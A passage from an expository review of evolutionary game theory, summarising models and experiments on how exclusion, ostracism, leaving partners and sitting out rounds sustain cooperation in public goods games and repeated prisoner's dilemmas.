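An authority can also refuse to admit people who won't pay, and ordinary members may be able to expel those who don't contribute. People leave voluntarily when they can do better elsewhere, but a defector surrounded by contributors usually can't. Expulsion forces defectors out while they could still benefit from others' contributions.

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2013) replaces punishers with excluders, who contribute and then shut defectors out before the group divides the proceeds. An expelled defector gets nothing, and each excluder gives up an amount κ for every defector in the group. The game is compulsory, the population is infinite, and contributors again get a share of the proceeds from their own contributions.

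In the running example, a lone excluder among four defectors expels all four and keeps the proceeds of its own contribution. It earns 3 − 1 − 4κ, while the average defector earns nothing. Excluders can therefore spread when rare if

κ < (r − 1)c / (N − 1),

which is 0.5 in the example. A lone punisher with γ = 0.3 ends up with −1.6 in the same position. A lone excluder who gives up 0.3 per defector ends up with 0.8, because expulsion leaves fewer people to share the proceeds. The limit is stricter in larger groups, falling to 0.22 in a group of ten. If κ is above the limit, excluders face a threshold like that of punishers. At κ = 1, they would have to make up half the population before they earned more than defectors.

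The condition assumes that a lone contributor can run the enterprise, as Fowler's model did and Hauert and colleagues objected. If the game needed at least two participants, the excluder would have to keep one of the defectors. It would then earn 1.5 − 1 − 3κ and could spread only if κ were below about 0.17. The excluder also has to be able to expel several defectors, because Sasaki and Uchida found that excluders who can expel only one each never spread when rare. In the example, such an excluder shares 3 with three remaining defectors and gets back 0.75 of the 1 it contributed, minus κ for the expulsion.

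Excluders also resist second-order free-riding. Suppose that a contributor has one defector in the group. If nobody expels the defector, the contributor loses rc/N, or 0.6. An excluder prevents this loss for κ. A cooperator avoids it for free if at least one of the other N − 2 members is an excluder, but otherwise bears it. If excluders make up a share z of the population, excluding therefore does better than cooperating when

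κ < (rc/N)(1 − z)^(N−2).

With κ = 0.1, every appearance of defectors raises the number of excluders relative to cooperators until excluders make up about 45 per cent of the population. Beyond that share, cooperators gain on excluders, because someone else will probably do the expelling. Sasaki and Uchida show that the population stays near this balance when defectors appear occasionally. Defectors do worse than cooperators once excluders exceed about 4.5 per cent, which leaves a wide margin of safety.

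Punishers have no such balance, because fining a defector never restores what the defector has taken from the pool. The excluders' advantage is another case of Simpson's paradox. In any group that contains both, a cooperator earns at least as much as an excluder, but of the two, only cooperators can end up in groups with no excluder to keep defectors out.

Once excluders are established, expulsion can deter defectors even if it often fails. A lone defector among four contributors earns 2.4 if nobody expels it, compared with the contributors' full payoff of 2. A one-in-six chance of expulsion is enough to cancel that advantage, and four excluders together reach that chance if each succeeds about 4.5 per cent of the time.

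Monitoring is a more serious problem because it can reduce excluders' earnings even when nobody defects. Cooperators then always earn more than excluders and eventually replace them, just as they replace the members of a fund that fines only defectors. Sasaki and Uchida suggest that the model fits teams and local enterprises in which people can easily see who contributes. They mention an experiment with young fishers in which the threat of ostracism could reduce overfishing. In another experiment, exclusion still worked when it lowered excluders' earnings in the short run, so people probably have reasons for expelling others besides the larger share they gain in the model.

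The timing of expulsion also matters when a group plays several rounds. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) finds that cooperators, defectors and excluders replace one another in a cycle when expulsion comes at the earliest stage. Later expulsion gives defectors more rounds to profit. In finite populations, timely expulsion can favour cooperation over defection.

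### Who decides on membership

Expulsion requires someone to judge the candidates, and the candidates may also judge the group. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated both decisions to find out which sustains cooperation. Their players see who else is in the group before deciding whether to join, unlike the non-participants in the earlier models.

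The simulations had 100 players, all defectors at the start. Each player had a fixed tendency to contribute or defect, a minimum standard for joining a group and a minimum standard for admitting others. Everyone knew everyone else's reputation, a score that began at zero, rose by one with each contribution and fell by one with each defection. In each round:

1. Chance divided the players into groups of about five candidates.
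2. Candidates joined if the group's reputation met their standard for joining, the group admitted those who met its standard for admission, or both conditions applied.
3. Members played one public goods game, and everyone left outside earned 0.
4. The members' reputations changed according to what they had done.

After ten rounds, players copied others in proportion to how much those others had earned in total, with a small chance of a random change. Each run lasted 10,000 such generations, and Nakamaru and Yokoyama averaged 100 runs. The multiplier was always between 1 and 2, so a player earned more by defecting than by cooperating, even in a group of two.

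A group's reputation was measured by its best, worst, average or median candidate. The standard for admission could be that of the strictest or most lenient member, the average or the median. The strictest standard requires every member's consent, and the most lenient admits anyone whom a single member accepts.

| Who decides | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the candidate | Cooperation never evolved, whichever measure of reputation candidates used |
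| The group, by unanimous consent or by its average standard | Cooperation evolved, especially with a high multiplier |
| The group, with one member's consent enough | Little or no cooperation |
| Both, with separate standards for joining and admitting | About as much cooperation as when only the group decided by consent or average |
| Both, with the same standard for joining and admitting | Less cooperation than with separate standards |

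Free choice fails because contributors can avoid a group of defectors but can't stop defectors from joining a good group. When candidates judged a group by its best member, one contributor with an excellent reputation could also attract others into a group full of defectors. If members control admission, they can keep the benefits of contributing among themselves. When random changes produce many defectors, strict admission standards leave most players outside with nothing, and the few contributors who still form groups earn more and spread again.

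Nakamaru and Yokoyama conclude that ostracism, rather than optional participation, sustains cooperation. Their set-up is unfavourable to exit. Even the ordinary exit cycle doesn't sustain oscillations when the multiplier is below 2, as it is here, and staying out yields 0, no more than belonging to a group of defectors. They did not simulate higher multipliers or a positive exit payoff, but expected that their results would still differ from those of Hauert and colleagues, because their players evaluate a group before joining it. Expulsion was also free, and everyone's reputation was public and accurate. The simulations therefore show that being able to inspect a group and walk away isn't enough to sustain cooperation under these conditions, but they don't show that exit is useless in general.

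Cooperation was slightly higher still when candidates judged a group by its worst member and the group admitted people unanimously or by its average standard. A savings club of eight or nine elderly women on Sado Island in Japan had a similar rule. One member told Nakamaru and a colleague in 2013 that a newcomer could join only if all the members agreed. Members of such clubs pay into a pot at every meeting and take turns receiving it, so someone who receives it early can profit by no longer paying.

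## Leaving partners and groups in repeated play

In most of the voluntary games described so far, people decide whether to take part before they know whom they will meet. If they meet the same partner repeatedly, they can see how the partner behaves and leave if the partner defects. Leaving is a sanction because the defector loses someone to exploit. But the option to leave also lets a defector cheat one partner after another.

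Theorists mostly study leaving with pairs who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a cooperator gives up c and the partner gains b. In the examples here, c = 1 and b = 3. Two cooperators earn 2 each per round, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1.

### Cooperate, and leave after a defection

The simplest rule is to cooperate with everyone and leave any partner who defects. Aktipis's *How to Walk Away* describes a 2004 simulation of individuals who moved around and played with those they met. Cooperators who followed this rule did better than "tit-for-tat" players, who stay and copy their partner's last move. These cooperators could also spread among defectors from smaller initial numbers than tit-for-tat players could.

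The rule of leaving a partner who defects requires no knowledge of anyone's reputation and no memory beyond the last round. It still brings cooperators together, because two cooperators have no reason to part, while a pair that includes a defector breaks up. As a result, cooperators spend most of their time in lasting pairs while defectors mostly search for new partners.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, calculated what happens in a large population where everyone, including defectors, leaves a partner who defects. One in six of the remaining pairs also separates by chance after each round, so two cooperators stay together for six rounds on average. The population can then settle at 82 per cent cooperators. The other figures in the table follow from the same assumptions.

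| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 82% | 18% |
| Share of those looking for a partner | 54% | 46% |
| Chance that the current partner cooperates | 88% | 54% |
| Average payoff per round | 1.63 | 1.63 |

New pairs form at random, but most cooperators are already in a pair, so defectors make up almost half of the people available. Unlike the one-shot exit cycle, this mixture is stable, because if defectors become more common, they meet one another more often and lose their advantage. People earn about four fifths of what full cooperation would give them, whereas in the exit cycle they earn only what they would have earned by staying out.

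For such a mixture to exist, two cooperators must expect to stay together for more than

[(b + c) / (b − c)]²

rounds, which is four in the example. Cooperators must also be common enough at the start. If pairs last six rounds, they need to make up more than 18 per cent of the population, and below that they die out. *Defectors' intolerance of others promotes cooperation in the repeated public goods game* gives the corresponding condition for a two-person public goods game with a multiplier r below 2, which is more than 1/(r − 1)² rounds. That is four rounds when r is 1.5, but 25 when r is 1.2.

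Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014), in *Leave and let leave*, tested whether the rule would prevail against other rules for staying or leaving. Each of their 400 simulated individuals always cooperated or always defected, and either always stayed or always left after a partner cooperated, and likewise after a partner defected, which gives eight possible strategies. When individuals died, newcomers copied strategies in proportion to their payoffs, except in 5 per cent of cases, when they picked one at random. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the example.

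Cooperation depended on how long individuals lived. It almost disappeared when the expected lifetime was less than about nine rounds, and became established from any starting point when it was above about 38. Between these values, the population could be in either a cooperative or a defecting state. With an expected lifetime of 20 rounds, both partners cooperated in 68 per cent of pairs while the cooperative state lasted. When newcomers picked a random strategy only 1 per cent of the time, the upper threshold rose from 38 to 182 rounds, because random changes help a population move out of defection and were now rarer.

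In one run, everyone began as a cooperator who never left a partner. Defectors soon spread by staying with these cooperators and leaving other defectors. But these cooperators earned so little that they died out, and the defectors ran short of people to exploit. Cooperators who left defectors then took over most of the population, although some defectors survived.

### Leaving or staying to retaliate

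A player whose partner has just defected can leave, or can stay and defect in return. Suppose the player expects to play five more rounds on average and the partner will never cooperate. Staying and defecting earns nothing from then on. Leaving brings a new partner, who is a cooperator with probability q. With a cooperator, the player earns 2 per round, or 10 in all. With another defector, the player loses 1 and leaves again. Leaving is therefore better if

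10q > 1 − q,

which means that more than one in 11 of the available partners must cooperate. If finding a partner costs k each time, the required share rises to (1 + k)/11. The table shows the expected total for a player who leaves every defector, compared with 0 for one who stays and defects.

| Cooperators among available partners | Searching is free | Each search costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.9 | −10.2 |
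| 25% | 4.4 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 4.2 |

The player could also stay, pay 0.3 to fine the partner, and cooperate in the next round to see whether the fine worked. If it did, the player earns 10 from then on, less the 0.3. Otherwise the player loses another 1 and goes back to defecting. When half of the available partners cooperate and searching is free, fining does better than leaving only if it reforms the partner more than 80 per cent of the time.

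Cant and Johnstone argue in *Self-serving punishment and the evolution of cooperation* (2006) that a threat to leave is more credible than a threat to punish. A punisher benefits only if defectors respond by cooperating, and defectors have a reason to respond only if punishers are already common, so neither punishing nor responding to it can easily spread without the other. Someone who leaves escapes further exploitation whatever the defector does next, so even the first individual to leave can benefit. Cant and Johnstone give the example of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but would gain more by eating the larger fish's tissue. Cleaners often refrain from doing so because the larger fish swim away when bitten.

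Leaving also reduces second-order free-riding, because a cooperator who stays with a defector avoids only the loss from searching for a new partner and keeps losing 1 per round.

The threat of leaving fails if better partners are too few or too hard to find, as in the table's top row and in the middle row when searching is difficult. People may also be unable to leave because of emotional commitment, reluctance to abandon something they have invested in, or fear of punishment for leaving (Aktipis 2015, *Principles of cooperation across systems*). If one partner can find a replacement much more easily than the other, Cant and Johnstone expect that partner to use the threat to extract more cooperation, so the threat need not lead to equal treatment.

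Even a credible threat to leave may do little harm to a defector if almost everyone else cooperates, because the defector can find another partner to exploit in the next round. Search costs can then help cooperation, because defectors have to search more often. Suppose cooperators change partners every five rounds on average and a lone defector changes every round. With a search cost of k, the defector earns 3 − k per round and the cooperators 2 − k/5, so the defector earns more only if k is below 1.25. The victims still gain by leaving as long as k is below about 10. Aktipis likewise reports that defectors did better than cooperators in the 2004 simulations only when the cost of finding new partners was low. Leaving works best when the search cost is high enough to deter someone who needs a new partner every round, but low enough that victims still leave.

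### Defecting and running

If players lose nothing by searching for a new partner and nobody knows a new partner's past, cooperation from the first round cannot be an equilibrium, a state in which nobody would gain by switching strategy. In a population that always begins by cooperating, a newcomer can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, earning 3 in every round while the others earn at most 2. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, point out that being able to leave rules out fully cooperative equilibria that exist when partners have to stay together.

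New partners can solve this by withholding cooperation at first. Suppose they both defect in the first round, cooperate from the second round on, and leave if the other defects after the first round. If a pair has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each round, they earn nothing in the first round and 2 in each later round, an average of 1.6 per round. A defector also earns nothing in the first round, takes 3 in the second if the pair survives, and then has to start again with a new partner, which gives an average of 1.33.

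The delay deters defectors because they have to go through it again with every new partner. It also reduces what cooperators earn by a fifth. One round is not always enough. If b is only 1.5 and pairs have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, partners must defect for three rounds before they start cooperating, which lowers their average earnings per round from 0.5 to about 0.36. During this opening period, which the literature calls the "trust-building phase", partners build trust by staying together rather than by defecting.

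After the delay, people could also respond to a defection by staying and defecting until the pair ends. Graser and colleagues compare this response with leaving. The table shows both responses for b = 3 and an 80 per cent chance of survival, with defectors who never choose to leave.

| Response to a defection after the first round | Stay and defect | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff when everyone responds this way | 1.6 | 1.6 |
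| Payoff of a lone defector among them | 0.48 | 1.33 |
| Share they need in order to earn more than defectors | 12.5% | 5% |

Staying is much harsher on a lone defector, who remains paired with someone who no longer cooperates. But when defectors are common, people who leave can keep looking until they meet someone who cooperates, and defectors then mostly meet other defectors. People who stay lose several rounds with each defector. Graser and colleagues proved that when the two responses compete in the same population, leaving earns more than staying wherever cooperation eventually prevails. Staying has an advantage only when defectors are so common that they are already winning.

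Cooperation can still break down by neutral drift, as punishment does in the one-off game. Cooperators who would tolerate a defection gradually replace those who would leave, until defectors can invade. If defectors appear before this has gone far, tolerant cooperators decline, and they decline more when the other cooperators respond to defection by leaving than when they respond by defecting. Leaving loses this advantage if exploration is so rare that tolerant cooperators take over the whole population before the first defector appears.

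Leaving also makes it easier for a population to escape universal defection. Defectors who leave after every round earn the same as defectors who stay, so they can take over by drift. A newcomer can then defect once, stay if the partner stays, and cooperate from then on. Newcomers who do this lose nothing against partners who always leave, and when two of them meet, they form a lasting pair. People who always leave therefore help cooperation start, much as non-participants do in the one-shot game.

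Graser and colleagues tested whether these advantages outweigh the defect-and-run problem by simulating populations of 100 with and without the option to leave. Strategies could be of almost any complexity. They varied b from 1 to 6 and the chance that a pair survives a round from 1 to 95 per cent. Cooperation was at least as high with the option to leave for every combination of values, and 42 per cent higher on average. That figure depends on the range of values tested, and would be larger if b stopped at 5 and smaller if it went up to 7. Cooperation still collapsed regularly with or without the option. Even at the most favourable values, cooperation averaged 78.5 per cent with the option to leave.

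### Leaving a group

A player who leaves a pair abandons only the partner who defected, but a player who leaves a group also abandons its other contributors. In the running example, a contributor grouped with three other contributors and one defector still earns 1.4, so leaving makes sense only if another group is likely to offer a higher payoff.

Aktipis extended the rule to groups in *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* (2011). The simulated individuals stayed in a group if enough of its members contributed, and otherwise wandered until they found another. At first, most individuals were defectors moving between small, short-lived groups. Groups with many contributors lasted longer, so their members had more time to benefit from them. Contributors eventually became common, groups grew larger, and individuals moved less. Aktipis reports that contributors did better than defectors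 for most parameter values tested, provided they left groups in which more than half of the members defected.

Departures that don't depend on anyone's behaviour can still help contributors. In Wardil and Amaral's *Cooperation in public goods games* (2018), groups of ten play several rounds, and after each round every player has a fixed probability of leaving permanently. Cooperators and defectors are equally likely to leave, but the group shrinks. Once it has fewer than about r members, contributors do better on average, as they do in the small groups of the one-shot voluntary game.

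This works only if the multiplier is large enough and players drop out at a suitable rate. If they leave too early, the game ends before contributors have benefited much from the small groups. If they stay too long, the group remains large until time runs out. The best chance of continuing is about 77 per cent per round with a limit of ten rounds, and about 98 per cent with a limit of 100. Better cooperation after people start leaving groups is therefore not by itself evidence that they are avoiding defectors.

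### Sitting out and coming back

Players can also sit out a round without leaving the group permanently. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) let the same players meet every round. Each player contributed, defected or sat out for a fixed income σ, depending on what everyone had done in the previous round. The multiplier was below 2, so the dilemma remained even in smaller groups.

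The most successful strategies contributed as long as everyone else did. After a defection, the whole group spent one round defecting and one round sitting out, in either order, and then started contributing again. With three players, r = 1.4, c = 1 and σ = 0.2, three rounds of full cooperation earn each player 1.2. A player who defects earns 0.93 in that round, nothing when everyone defects and 0.2 when everyone sits out. The total is 1.13, so defecting earns less than cooperating.

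Responding with only one round of defection would deter less, because a player earns 0.93 by defecting once but only 0.8 by cooperating for two rounds. In groups of three, that response works only if r is at least 1.5, while the longer one can work from about 1.29. A player who remembers only the last round can carry out the longer response, because they can distinguish universal defection from universal withdrawal and act differently after each.

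In simulations that began with everyone defecting, cooperation rose to about 94 per cent. The population used the strategies just described more than 96 per cent of the time, although they made up less than 1 per cent of those available. When Chen and colleagues removed them, cooperation fell to 71.5 per cent, and when they also removed strategies that differed from these in a single response, it fell to 40 per cent. Under comparable conditions, neither repeated play without the option to sit out nor a one-shot game with that option produced high cooperation.

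In the one-shot game, a higher exit payoff σ draws people away from defectors, but in repeated play it weakens the threat of exit by making a round of sitting out less unpleasant for the player who caused it. In the example, the threat stops working when σ exceeds about 0.27, although full cooperation yields 0.4 per round. In the simulations, a small exit payoff was likewise enough to sustain cooperation, and a large one reduced it. When attempts to sit out could fail, forcing players to repeat their previous action, cooperation fell sharply only if more than 90 per cent of attempts failed.

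### Experiments with partners

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 264 students in Beijing, using payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1. In one group, partners had to stay together until the computer separated them, with a probability of one in six after each round. In three other groups, either partner could also choose to leave. In a fifth group, everyone got a new partner in every round. The table shows how often the students cooperated.

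| | First 10 rounds | Rounds 51 to 60 | All 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners had to stay | 64% | 80% | 72% |
| Partners could leave | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| New partner every round | 39% | 28% | 32% |

Students who could leave their partners cooperated less than students who had to stay, the opposite of what Graser and colleagues found in their simulations. Students who could leave still cooperated much more than those whose partners constantly changed, and their level of cooperation was stable. At these payoffs, average earnings are proportional to cooperation, so students who had to stay also earned the most.

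Part of the explanation is that the students left less consistently than players do in the models. Although 85 per cent of them were more likely to leave after a defection than after cooperation, cooperators left only 33 per cent of the time when their partner had just defected. Defectors left cooperators in 35 per cent of cases, which is the defect-and-run behaviour that makes leaving a problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the predicted 82 per cent and the observed 56 per cent to the many pairs with a defector that stayed together.

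The experiment doesn't refute the simulations, which average over long periods in which cooperation repeatedly collapses and recovers. The students who had to stay started at 64 per cent cooperation, so they never had to escape widespread defection, which is when leaving should help most. The experiment also had only one group in which partners had to stay, and a group's early experience can influence all its later rounds.

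*Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* reports an experiment that varied how often people could change partners. Changing partners raised cooperation, and even infrequent changes had a large effect. With ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperators mostly avoided defectors when choosing partners and did not end existing relationships with them. When the experimenters changed the payoffs to favour ending such relationships, cooperators ended them, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer. This fits the argument that people use the threat to leave when leaving benefits them.

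If leaving can replace punishment, people should punish more when they cannot escape a bad partner. Barclay and Raihani started from this prediction in *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (2016) and had people play a repeated game both with and without a choice of partner. Arai (2022) found consistent evidence among 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. Those who thought that people around them had many opportunities to find new partners punished less and returned favours more. The experiment also varied a cue about whether partners could switch. Participants noticed the cue, but their willingness to punish was related to the conditions in their own social lives instead. The link is therefore a correlation, and people less inclined to punish may also differ in other ways.
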